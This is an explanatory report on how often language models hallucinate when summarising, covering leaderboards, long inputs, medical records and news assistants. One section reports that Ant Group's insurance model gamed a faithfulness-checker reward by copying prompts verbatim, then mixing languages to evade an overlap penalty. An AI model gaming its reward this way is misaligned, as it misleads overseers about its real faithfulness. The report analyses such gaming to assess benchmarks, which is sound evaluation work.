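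*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that models that can run with reasoning on or off, such as Qwen3, still do some reasoning when told not to. Comparisons between the two modes may therefore understate how much reasoning helps or harms faithfulness.

### Length and copying

Summary length doesn't explain the order of models on Vectara's leaderboard, although shorter summaries should have an advantage. Ant Group's finix_s1_32b has the lowest hallucination rate, 1.8%, with summaries that average 172 words. Llama 3.3 70B has a rate of 4.1%, with summaries that average 65 words. If errors were independent and equally likely throughout a summary, these rates would amount to about 1% per 100 words for finix_s1_32b and 6% for Llama.

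Copying is harder to rule out as an explanation for a low hallucination rate. A summary made of whole sentences from the source is nearly always faithful, so a model may score well only because it copies a lot. The amount of copying varies widely between summarisers. Katwe and colleagues measured four older ones and found that 97% of the words in summaries by BART, a model trained on news highlights, also appeared in the source, compared with about 70% for Pegasus. They rated Pegasus a high hallucination risk on 22 of 50 CNN and Daily Mail articles, but they inferred this from how little it copied and didn't check the summaries for errors. High word overlap also doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because a summary can swap two people's names while using only words from the source.

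Yuan and Zhang found that the prompting methods that reworded the source most had the lowest SummaC scores, while the reasoning models copied relatively more and scored higher. This counts against the idea that reasoning models get flagged because they reword more heavily, at least for the three OpenAI models in that study. Some of the reasoning models' good scores may come from copying, since a copied sentence is easy to match for a checker that compares sentences.

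Vectara publishes each model's average summary length but no measure of copying, so readers can't tell how much copying contributes to a low hallucination rate. Vectara could easily add the share of each summary's five-word sequences that also appear in the source.

### How Ant Group trained a model to score 0.6%

The best evidence that HHEM rewards copying comes from a team that trained a model with it. *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes INS-S1-32B, which Ant Group built from Qwen3-32B for insurance work. The last stage of training was reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and a reward steers it towards those that score well. The team derived the first version of this reward from HHEM scores, according to an appendix.

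Under the first version of the reward, the model copied its prompt word for word. The team added a penalty for long stretches of overlap, and the model began to mix Chinese and English, which evaded the overlap check. A third version required a single language, but the model fell into repetitive sentence patterns, so a fourth penalised those as well. The finished model had an HHEM rate of 0.6%, down from 2.8% for Qwen3-32B. Its average score on general tests fell only slightly, from 79.25 to 78.70, which helps explain why general ability is a poor guide to a model's rank on this leaderboard.

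INS-S1-32B may well be the model on Vectara's leaderboard under another name. A copy of the August 2025 leaderboard at Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects, lists Ant Group's Finix-S1-32B in first place, also with 32 billion parameters and a rate of 0.6%. AntTech's September 2025 article *How Reinforcement Learning Cuts Hallucinations in Large Language Models* reports that Ant's insurance team reached first place on the HHEM leaderboard through reinforcement learning, and lists Qwen3-32B among the models the team trained. The article doesn't name the winning model, so the link is inferred from the matching company, size, score and ranking.

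The accounts also differ about the reward. AntTech describes a language model as the main judge, with penalties for copied or stiff text. The main text of the paper by Zhu and colleagues also describes a Qwen3-30B judge that assesses faithfulness, and only the appendix mentions HHEM as a source of the reward. The team may have used both judges at different stages. It is documented that Ant Group tuned INS-S1-32B against HHEM and then reported its HHEM score. It probably did the same for finix_s1_32b, but this is unconfirmed.

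If finix_s1_32b was trained against HHEM, its first place is weaker evidence of faithfulness than the same score would be for a model trained without HHEM. Training against a checker teaches a model to avoid what the checker flags, including real errors, but the model can still make errors the checker misses. The model's low hallucination rate holds up on Vectara's new articles, which are private and scored with a later version of HHEM, so it hasn't just memorised the old test. But the two versions of HHEM may miss the same errors. Human labels or an unrelated checker would be a better test, but outsiders can't easily run one because Ant Group's Hugging Face page listed only two models in July 2026, and neither was finix_s1_32b.

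Mockingbird-2-Echo, a model made by Vectara itself, ranked near the top of the August 2025 leaderboard with a hallucination rate of 0.9%. Vectara also makes the checker, but it isn't possible to tell from the ranking alone whether the company used the model to train the checker or the checker to train the model.

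## How does the rate change with the length and number of source documents?

Vectara sorted its leaderboard's 7,731 articles into ten groups by length, and HHEM generally flagged a larger share of summaries as hallucinated in the groups with longer articles. Vectara's announcement gives the rates only in a chart. The trend alone doesn't show that longer input makes models less accurate, because other things also change with article length.

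### What else changes with length

Longer articles allow longer summaries. Vectara's prompt caps a summary at 20% of the article, which is 100 words for a 500-word article and 500 words for a 2,500-word one. If a claim takes about 20 words, those summaries have room for 5 and 25 claims. Suppose a model gets 1% of its claims wrong whatever the length of the article, and errors are independent. The share of summaries with at least one error is then

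1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9% for 5 claims

1 − 0.99²⁵ ≈ 22.2% for 25 claims.

The rate more than quadruples, even though the model is just as faithful per claim. Models don't have to use the whole allowance, so real summaries probably grow more slowly than this. But even a summary with 10 or 11 claims would have double the rate of one with 5. Vectara doesn't publish the average summary length for each group of articles, so readers can't estimate how much of the rise comes from longer summaries.

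Longer articles may also be more complex, and splitting each length group into simple and complex articles would separate the two effects.

Long sources are also harder for the checker. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, tested checkers on eight sets of human-labelled summaries whose sources averaged between about 770 and 7,600 words. GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 64.1% and Bespoke-MiniCheck 63.3%, compared with 77.4% and 73.5% in tests by Tamber and colleagues, which used different datasets. GPT-4o's accuracy also depended on the order of the source documents, changing by up to 7.8 points on one set of news summaries when the articles were rearranged.

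Among newer models in *LongNovel*, Claude Sonnet 4.5's balanced accuracy fell from 75.5% on passages of about 16,000 tokens to 67.0% on passages of about 100,000, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rose from 78.5% to 83.0%. The group with the longest passages has only 100 summaries, so these figures have margins of error of seven to nine points, and chance could explain either change. If a checker's specificity fell from 95% on short articles to 90% on long ones, it would wrongly flag about five more of every hundred faithful summaries.

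Human labels can distort the trend the other way. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators tend to pass summaries that are mostly right, and simulated annotators who pass any summary with at least half of its sentences faithful. If one sentence in ten is wrong, such an annotator would fail 2.8% of three-sentence summaries but only about 0.1% of nine-sentence ones. An annotator who failed every summary containing a wrong sentence would fail 27% and 61%. Real annotators probably fall in between, so a rate based on whole-summary labels could hide an increase in errors.

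### Rates per sentence and errors near the end

Counting errors by sentence or claim avoids most of these problems. Yang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B summarise Wikipedia texts of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, asking for summaries of 200 to 250 words for the shortest texts and 1,600 to 2,000 words for the longest. GPT-4 then checked the summaries sentence by sentence. The faithfulness score was 83.3% for the shortest texts and 86.8% for the longest, with no clear trend in between.

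A leaderboard that counts whole summaries would probably still have shown a rise, because the longer summaries had more sentences that could be wrong. This result comes from one small, dated model, and 8,000 tokens is only a quarter of the length of Vectara's longest articles.

As described earlier, most of the four models in the study made more errors near the end of a summary. The length of the source made little difference to this pattern. The increase in errors also appeared in summaries of 100 to 200 words, but it was steeper in longer ones.

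Yang and colleagues considered whether the late decline is normal for summaries, since writers tend to put the main points first and minor details last. They compared Llama's summaries of news articles with human-written ones. The human summaries became less faithful in the middle and then recovered, while Llama's became less faithful towards the end. The team also measured attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. As the output grew, most models gave more weight to what they had already written. Mistral 7B, which largely lacked the late decline, did not. That fits the idea that models draw less on the source as they write, but a correlation across four models is weak evidence for a cause.

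The checker may also exaggerate the decline. It compared each claim with one piece of the source at a time, so it could mark down a correct closing statement that drew on several pieces.

### Where the information sits in the source

Models may also summarize the middle of a long source less faithfully than its beginning and end. Wan and colleagues tested this with six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, on sources made up of several documents or sections. They used MiniCheck to find the document that best supported each summary sentence, then compared the support scores by the document's position. On four of the six datasets, sentences matched to the middle documents generally scored lower than those matched to the first or last. The other two showed no consistent dip, and on one of them Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores were highest for the middle documents.

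The team then moved the most important documents to the beginning, middle or end and had GPT-4o summarise each version. The table shows the faithfulness scores in percent.

| Source material | Documents or sections | Average total words | Important first | Important in middle | Important last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts (MultiXScience) | 5 | 805 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| Medical papers (PubMed) | 5 | 2,850 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
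| News (MultiNews) | 5 | 4,926 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| Scientific papers | 5 | 5,826 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| News and conversations (SummHay) | 100 | 87,913 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

Document order hardly mattered for three of the five datasets. But on SummHay, by far the longest, GPT-4o scored 22 points higher with the important documents at the end than at the beginning. The middle wasn't the worst position there, so the rule that models neglect the middle is too simple for very long sources.

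In a third test, Wan and colleagues added documents one at a time. Faithfulness fell at first and then recovered on the medical and scientific papers, and it rose steadily for most models on the news articles. Some of that improvement may come from the scoring method, which uses each summary sentence's best score across all the documents, so every added document is another chance for a match.

### Summaries of several documents

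Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) varied the number of documents more systematically in *From Single to Multi*. They took news articles and conversations of about 750 words, each with a list of the points it contained, and grouped them into sets of 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10, with 500 sets of each size. Five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, summarised each set's information on one subtopic as bullet points. GPT-4o mini compared the bullets with the listed points and counted any bullet that matched none as hallucinated.

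Going from 2 documents to 10 changed most models' rates by no more than about five percentage points, but Gemini's rose by up to ten. The number of documents affected coverage much more clearly, with models leaving out more of the relevant points as the sets grew.

The hallucination rates, which reach 45% of the content for news and 75% for conversations, include more than unfaithful statements. A bullet could be true to the documents and still count as hallucinated if it was off the subtopic, repeated another bullet or was too general. When the team read more than 700 bullets from the two-document sets, fabrications made up at most 9% of each model's errors on news. Bullets that distorted a detail, such as by turning one person's opinion into a general claim, made up another 9% to 37%. For example, if 30% of a model's bullets counted as hallucinated and a quarter of those misstated the documents,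 about 7.5% of its bullets would be unfaithful.

As the number of documents grew, models did generally get worse at declining to summarize subtopics that the documents never discussed. The team told the five models, all now old, to reply "No insights found" in such cases, but GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a summary anyway about 79% of the time and GPT-4o about 44%. Llama 3.1 70B did best, with a drop of less than eight points as documents were added.

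### Evidence from question answering

*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) describes RIKER, a benchmark from the company Kamiwaza AI. It tests newer models on much longer inputs, but the models answer questions instead of writing summaries. A program fills a database with invented facts, then uses templates to turn them into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. Because the correct answers are known in advance, scoring needs no human labels or model judge. The shortest input has 110 documents in about 32,000 tokens, and the longest has 637 in about 200,000.

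RIKER's "faithfulness" score is the share of correct answers to two kinds of question. Some ask for a fact from a single document. Others are unanswerable because they ask about people or details that don't appear in the documents, and the model should say so. The table gives this score, followed by the share of unanswerable questions for which the model invented an answer.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
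|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 86.0 / 40.9 | 93.4 / 9.6 | 88.1 / 15.2 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 87.1 / 28.4 | 84.6 / 40.0 | 77.7 / 36.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.1 / 28.4 | 78.4 / 47.1 | 71.4 / 48.9 |
| GLM-4.6 | 93.0 / 10.2 | 89.1 / 22.9 | 43.0 / 78.6 |

Mistral-Large-3 lost about nine points between the shortest and longest inputs, while GLM-4.6 fell far more. Qwen3-Next-80B's 40.9% at 32,000 tokens seems to show an improvement, but it comes from only 11 questions about missing information, each asked eight times. In a larger follow-up, the same model got 7.0% at that length.

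That follow-up, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026), covered 35 models with downloadable weights, though not Mistral-Large-3. The lowest rate of invented answers for any model was 1.2% at 32,000 tokens, 3.2% at 128,000 and 10.3% at 200,000. The first two figures are for GLM-4.5, which can't take 200,000 tokens, so part of the last increase comes from its absence. The rate for Qwen3-Next-80B, the lowest at 200,000 tokens, rose more gradually, from 7.0% at 32,000 to 8.0% at 128,000 and 10.3% at 200,000.

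None of these figures is a rate for summaries. Mistral's 77.7 means that it answered about 78% of the questions correctly, not that 22% of the statements in its summaries would be unsupported. A model answering a question has to find one particular fact, while a model writing a summary can leave out anything it isn't sure of. Missing a fact lowers a model's RIKER score but would only be an omission in a summary. The questions about missing information most resemble a request to summarise a topic that the documents don't cover. On those questions, the results agree with Belem and colleagues' finding that longer inputs usually make invention more likely.

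### Book-length summaries

For whole books, the best estimates come from people who had already read them. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired 14 such readers to check 3,158 claims in summaries of 26 novels, which averaged 121,000 tokens. The readers judged 91% of Claude 3 Opus's claims faithful, 78% of GPT-4's and GPT-4 Turbo's, 72% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's and 69% of Mixtral's. Most of the remaining claims were partly supported, and 2% to 11% were plainly unfaithful. Claude's summaries had about 23 claims each, so if errors were independent, nearly nine in ten summaries would contain at least one claim that was wrong or only partly right. Checking the five summaries of one book took about 11 hours and cost $200, not counting the time spent reading the book. Checking is slow because the evidence may be scattered across the story, and half of the unfaithful claims the team analysed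 could be refuted only by indirect reasoning. Software was a poor substitute, as the best automatic checker, Claude 3 Opus with the entire book in its prompt for every claim, scored an F1 of only 58 at finding unfaithful claims. *LongNovel* reaches similar lengths at lower cost, partly by planting errors in human-written summaries, but that design measures how well checkers find errors, so it doesn't show how often summarisers make them.

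### Does summarising in parts help?

A common way to handle a long document is to have the model summarise it in chunks and merge the results. Studies disagree on whether this makes the summary more faithful. When Yang and colleagues tried it with Llama 3.1 8B on 7,000-token texts, the average entailment score rose from about 0.72 to 0.77, and the gap between the last fifth of the summary and the rest shrank from 10.3 points to 2.0. But when Wan and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise each document separately and merge the summaries, the results were less faithful than with a single prompt on every dataset they tried. Updating one running summary document by document also did worse than a single prompt.

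The length of the summaries may explain the disagreement. Yang and colleagues asked for well over a thousand words, and splitting the job meant the model didn't have to write them all at once. The summaries in the other study were mostly around 200 words, so there was less decline toward the end for splitting to prevent, while every merge gave the model another chance to introduce an error. The two studies also used different models, and neither team tested both lengths with the same model. In *FABLES*, GPT-4 worked through novels in chunks of about 2,000 tokens and GPT-4 Turbo in chunks of up to 100,000, and their shares of faithful claims were almost identical, but this is only a hint about the effect of splitting because the models differed. Overall, splitting looks more promising for a long, detailed summary than for a short one, at least with models like these.

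## How often do summaries of medical records contain unsupported statements?

Clinicians have checked many medical summaries by hand, so most rates in this field don't depend on an automatic checker. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of AI-generated medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies in which hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%. The studies differ in their source texts and in whether they count claims, sentences or whole summaries.

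In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025), Williams, Bains and colleagues had GPT-4 summarise doctors' notes from 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues examined notes that GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of mock consultations with family doctors. Discharge summaries tell outside doctors what happened during a hospital stay, and a model must combine many notes to write one. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) tested a model on this task in San Francisco, and Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a pilot in which doctors received new drafts every morning.

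In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (2026), Zhu, Pan and colleagues compared newer models with physicians on 256 poisoning cases in China. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports the most recent rate, from a study by Bodanki and colleagues of a tool built into hospital record software.

| Study | Source text | Model or tool | Unit, and who judged | Unsupported | Contradicted | Omissions |
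|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | One emergency note | GPT-4, June 2023 | Summaries; two residents | 42% | 10% | 47% |
| Asgari and colleagues | One consultation transcript | GPT-4, June 2023 | Sentences; two doctors | 1.47% (both kinds) | – | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* | All notes from a stay of 3 to 6 days | GPT-4 Turbo, 2024 | Errors per summary; two hospital physicians | 0.23 | 0.93 | 1.75 |
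| Stanford University | Admission and progress notes | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Summaries; treating physicians | 2% | 20% | 25% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Two earlier notes | GPT-5.1, November 2025 | Errors per record; three emergency physicians | 0.24 | 0.62 | 1.45 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Two earlier notes | DeepSeek-V3.2, November 2025 | Errors per record; three emergency physicians | 0.26 | 0.68 | 1.62 |
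| Yesil Science | Hospital record | Epic IP Insights, reported 2026 | Claims; automatic detector | 11.79% (all flagged claims) | – | – |

The studies' categories only roughly match the table's columns. For example, Zhu and colleagues count some contradictions as fabrications, so the table lists them as unsupported. The GPT-4 models are very old, and newer models have also replaced GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

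### GPT-4 in the emergency department

The emergency notes had a median length of about 800 words, and GPT-4's summaries about 235. The prompt included an instruction not to add anything that wasn't in the note. Only 33% of GPT-4's summaries were free of unsupported statements, contradictions and omissions, compared with 10% for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The 42% probably overstates how often GPT-4 would have invented something when summarizing an ordinary note. The university had removed identifying details from the notes, and GPT-4 sometimes filled in the gaps. Of the 48 hallucinations that Williams and colleagues list, 15 filled such gaps. Another 24 concerned follow-up care, such as advice on when to return to hospital. This advice was often suitable, but it wasn't in the doctor's note. Not counting the filled gaps, invented instructions and return advice as errors raised the share of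 error-free summaries from 33% to 47%.

The more serious follow-up errors included 11 cases in which GPT-4 gave details of specialist follow-up that nobody had arranged. A family doctor who reads such a summary may assume that a specialist is taking over.

### 1.5% of sentences and 42% of summaries

The rate in the emergency study is almost 30 times the 1.47% that Asgari and colleagues found, mostly because it counts summaries and theirs counts sentences. They checked 450 notes with 12,999 sentences, or about 29 per note, and found 191 hallucinated sentences. If these errors fell at random, about 35% of the notes would contain at least one. If no note had more than one, the share would be 191 out of 450, or 42%, the same as in the emergency study. The true share must be lower because some notes had several.

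If sentences in GPT-4's emergency summaries averaged 15 words, each summary had about 16 sentences, and 48 hallucinations in 100 summaries would affect about 3% of sentences. The two studies' rates therefore differ by a factor of about two, or by less if the filled gaps are excluded.

### How the prompt changed the rate

The 1.47% is an average over 18 set-ups, each tested on 25 consultations, and isn't the rate for any one tool. It apparently includes one set-up in which clinicians wrote the notes and another that started from a deliberately flawed note. The table shows the number of errors in 25 notes for five of the set-ups. A *major* error is one that could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected it.

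| Set-up | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with a template and brief style rules | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| Revised template and more detailed style rules | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| Extract a list of facts first, then write the note | 25 | 47 | 188 |
| Fill in fixed fields, first version | 4 or fewer | 61 | 130 |
| Fill in fixed fields, with detailed style rules | 2 | 0 | 54 |

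The detailed style rules for GPT-4 included keeping quantities and recording important negative findings, such as the absence of a fever. They evidently reduced omissions, but the drop from four major hallucinations to one is small enough to be due to chance.

Extracting facts before summarizing raised the total number of hallucinated sentences from 9 to 54, more than a quarter of all those in the study. The added step gave the model another opportunity to make errors, much as merging partial summaries did for GPT-4o on long documents.

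Asgari and colleagues worked for Tortus AI, a company whose product writes such notes. They refined most of their prompts on the same consultations they used to test them, so their best results would probably be somewhat worse on new patients. Real consultations may also be messier than mock ones.

### What the 12% counts

Bodanki and colleagues collected 706 summaries from IP Insights, a tool by the record software company Epic, at a group of seven hospitals. An automatic detector split 671 of them into 40,452 claims and flagged 11.79% of the claims. That is about seven flagged claims in a summary of 60, so unless the flagged claims were heavily concentrated in some summaries, nearly every summary contained at least one. The 12% in the title of the Yesil Science article is this share of claims, though the title could be taken to mean that 12% of the summaries contained an invention.

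The detector agreed with physicians on 96.95% of 295 claims and disagreed on nine. If it was wrong equally often on the other summaries, the true rate would be between about 9%, if all its mistakes were false alarms, and about 15%, if all were misses. But the 295 claims came from only five summaries, too few to show how accurate the detector is across a varied group of patients.

Yesil Science calls the flagged claims fabricated, but doesn't report how many contradicted the record and how many went beyond it. It also doesn't report whether the detector searched the whole record or only the notes the tool had used. That difference could matter a great deal, because the tool used only 5.8% of the available notes on average. A detector restricted to those notes might flag a true statement that came from another part of the record.

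Limits on input may explain why the tool used so few notes. A related Epic tool for outpatient records takes at most 24,000 characters or 30 notes, according to a trial registration reproduced by Syfrah. A summary based on a small part of the record will almost certainly leave things out, and the 12% doesn't include omissions.

The difference between 12% of claims and 1.5% of sentences probably comes from the longer and more scattered source, the design of the tool, and the use of an automatic detector instead of doctors. Counting claims instead of sentences can't explain a difference this large, since a sentence usually contains at least one claim.

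### Physicians' own errors

A model's error rate is more informative when compared with that of the doctors who would otherwise write the summary. In the San Francisco discharge study, physicians reviewed 100 pairs of summaries without knowing which ones GPT-4 Turbo had written. The poisoning study had a similar blinded design. The table gives the average number of errors per document.

| Writer | Unsupported | Contradicted or inaccurate | Omissions | All errors |
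|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, discharge summaries | 0.23 | 0.93 | 1.75 | 2.91 |
| Physicians, discharge summaries | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 1.82 |
| GPT-5.1, poisoning records | 0.24 | 0.62 | 1.45 | 2.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, poisoning records | 0.26 | 0.68 | 1.62 | 2.56 |
| Physicians, poisoning records | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 1.38 |

In both studies, the models made unsupported statements about as often as the physicians did, but left out roughly twice as much. Some of the physicians' unsupported statements may be correct, because a doctor who treated the patient can add something true that nobody had yet written down, as the BBC journalists did in their introductions.

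The poisoning records also require more than a summary, including a diagnosis and a treatment plan. One of GPT-5.1's "fabrications" was an order for a lower level of nursing care than a critically ill patient needed, which is more an error of judgement than of summarising.

Other comparisons are less consistent. In *Physician- versus Large Language Model-Generated Clinical Summaries in the Emergency Department*, reviewers rated a model's one-line summaries more accurate than physicians' (4.18 versus 3.40). *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* found that physicians scored higher than the model for correctness (4.90 versus 4.52) on the longer notes that emergency doctors pass to colleagues on the wards.

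Length seems to account for some of the omissions. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 pairs of summaries from a Dutch hospital. GPT-4o's summaries were more concise than the physicians' and about as correct, but less complete. Both reviewers trusted 85.3% of GPT-4o's summaries and 95.5% of the physicians'. Since the correctness scores hardly differed, missing information is the more likely reason for the lower trust.

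A model can also look more faithful if its summaries include less information. *A pilot feasibility study comparing large language models in extracting key information* tested three models on intensive care records from Ireland. Only GPT-4 hallucinated, but the other two models wrote less complete summaries.

Most hospitals intend doctors to edit the drafts, but editing doesn't remove every unsupported statement. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, gave trainee doctors ten minutes to read a record and three minutes to improve each summary, without telling them who had written it. Senior physicians compared pairs of edited summaries 200 times. They found more false content in the summary that began as a model's draft in 52 comparisons, less in 19, and no difference in 129. Most of the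 differences were slight, and the edited model drafts were also more complete. The tool used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and worked from summaries of summaries, which often led it to put events in the wrong order.

### Which parts of a note attract errors

The plan, where a doctor sets out treatment and follow-up, is the section most likely to contain invented content. Williams and colleagues found most of GPT-4's hallucinations in the plan and in a section for other events. In the consultation notes, major hallucinations were also most common in the plan. Doctors' plans tend to contain standard advice, so a model can easily add it when the source has none.

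Models also add plausible details when they extract diagnostic clues from psychiatric interview notes. In *Performance of Open-Source Large Language Models in Psychiatry*, a model sometimes reported sleep problems in a depressed patient whose notes didn't mention any. Of the clues it drew from notes in Korean, 30.2% had no support in the text, compared with 13.4% when it worked from English translations.

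Of the emergency summaries, 20% left out a relevant finding from the physical examination and 10% left out something from the history of the complaint. In the consultation notes, 55% of major omissions concerned the patient's current problem, while 10% concerned the explanations and plan.

The mix of errors depends on the kind of document. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, a study at a Japanese hospital, found 19 hallucinations and one omission. Nine of the hallucinations concerned physical function, which is central to a rehabilitation summary. Most of the 19 mixed up information from different contexts. The six outright fabrications were more serious, and five of them were rated major.

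### An invented fact against a missing one

Asgari and colleagues rated 44% of the hallucinated sentences in the consultation notes as major, compared with 16.7% of the omitted ones. But omissions were about nine times as common, so major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by 286 to 84. The reported rates of 1.47% for hallucinations and 3.45% for omissions make this gap look smaller because the first is a share of the notes' sentences and the second is a share of the sentences in the much longer transcripts.

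In the emergency study, one senior physician scored each of GPT-4's errors from 0 (no potential for harm) to 7 (potential for death). The average was 0.57. Hallucinations averaged less (0.42) than omissions (0.67), probably because so many hallucinations were routine advice. But the highest-scoring error, at 6, was a hallucination. GPT-4 filled a redacted gap by stating that a patient's vertigo was likely due to a stroke, when the diagnosis was migraine. Two omissions scored 4, including one where GPT-4 left out that staff had activated the emergency stroke team.

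In the discharge study, six of GPT-4 Turbo's errors scored 4 or more, and five of those were omissions. The physicians' summaries had five errors that scored this high, all omissions. The average harm per error was almost identical for GPT-4 Turbo and the physicians, but reviewers rated GPT-4 Turbo's summaries more harmful overall (0.84 against 0.36), as expected given that they had more errors.

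The harm results for poisoning records are harder to use. Zhu and colleagues report that the models produced significantly more high-harm records than physicians did, with 8 of 256 for DeepSeek, 5 for GPT-5.1 and 2 for physicians. But by a standard test on those counts, chance alone would produce differences this large about 16% of the time. They also report no significant difference in average harm, although their published averages and standard deviations imply a clear difference in the physicians' favour.

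Stanford's physicians judged 88 of 100 unedited drafts to have no potential for harm. The only draft they rated as likely to cause moderate harm reported a switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics but omitted that the patient had already finished a nine-day course and was taking the tablets to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. Two independent reviewers later decided that the omission posed no risk. The 2% hallucination rate could be too low, because the 100 drafts were not a random sample (doctors had chosen to use 88 of them) and busy doctors giving feedback may miss errors that a dedicated reviewer would catch.

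The Stanford researchers argued that doctors could spot the omissions when they reviewed the drafts, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. Many of the omissions concerned plans for stable chronic conditions, or doubts about the diagnosis that the draft didn't fully convey. The researchers' argument applies to a doctor who knows the patient. A family doctor who receives only the finished summary can question an odd-looking statement but has no way to notice that something is missing.

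## How do rates differ for news, meetings, legal texts and other languages?

In October 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, reported that 45% of AI assistants' answers to news questions had at least one significant issue. This is the best-known error rate for AI and news, but it isn't a hallucination rate for summaries. The assistants had to find their own sources, and the journalists who graded the answers also marked them down for missing links and thin context.

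### The broadcasters' studies

The BBC ran the first study alone and published it in February 2025. Its journalists reviewed 362 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to Press Gazette, the BBC lifted its usual block on these services accessing its website for the test. Research Live's *BBC research finds ‘significant issues’ over accuracy of AI responses* reports that 51% of the answers had significant issues and 91% had at least some issue. Nieman Lab gives two narrower figures that measure faithfulness more closely: 19% of the answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors, and 13% of the quotes credited to BBC articles differed from the original or didn't appear in it.

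The second study, the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), involved 22 broadcasters in 18 countries. They put the same 30 questions to the free versions of the four assistants in May and June 2025 and graded 2,709 answers. The reviewers didn't know which assistant had written each answer (DW, 2025). An issue counted as significant if it could materially mislead the user (EBU and BBC companion toolkit). The table shows the percentage of answers with significant issues.

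| Assistant | Any issue | Sourcing | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76 | 72 | about 10 |
| Copilot | 37 | 15 | 23 |
| ChatGPT | 36 | 24 | about 10 |
| Perplexity | 30 | 15 | about 10 |
| All four | 45 | 31 | 14 |

Gemini raises the overall figure a lot; the other three assistants average about 34%. The assistants differed much less on accuracy, with significant problems in 18% to 22% of answers.

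### Bad sources and misstated sources

Neither the sourcing figure nor the accuracy figure is a rate of unfaithful statements. The sourcing figure includes answers whose claims weren't supported by the cited source, which is a faithfulness problem, but it also includes answers with no links. Gemini gave no direct link in 42% of its answers. About another 30% had links but still had a significant sourcing problem, twice the total for Copilot or Perplexity. Some of those links led to the wrong publisher. The broadcasters had asked the assistants to use their content where possible, and Gemini's answers often cited a broadcaster as the source but linked to another publisher.

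The accuracy question was whether the answer was true, so it covers both relying on an unsuitable source and misstating a suitable one. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. The article was almost 20 years old, but it may well support the statement, in which case a faithfulness checker would pass it. Gemini told the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT that US tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items", but the White House page it cited described the tariffs as a punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking. A model can also misstate a source in this way when a user supplies the document.

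Misstatements are easiest to find in direct quotes, because a reviewer only has to compare the quoted words with the cited page. Of the 1,053 answers that contained quotes, 12% had significant problems with them. Perplexity gave three quotes in an answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham. Two appear to be invented, and the third changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions". An assistant can make fewer of these errors by quoting less. Copilot used the fewest quotes, and only 4% of its answers with quotes had significant problems with them.

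News is hard for these assistants mainly because it changes. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries will host the 2026 World Cup. Assistants often combined articles from different dates. In one answer, Copilot named Francis as the current pope and also gave the date of his death. Summarizing a month's coverage carries the same risk, which summarizing a single article mostly avoids.

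### Later news tests

Among answers graded by the BBC, the share with significant issues fell from 51% in the first round to 37% of 237 answers in the second. A drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance, although the questions also changed. The drop in accuracy problems, from 31% to 25%, could be due to chance. The first round used paid versions of some assistants and the second used free ones, so the comparison may understate the improvement.

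*EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, 2026) shows that the EBU was still citing the October 2025 figures in July 2026. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) describes a Polish replication with similar results.

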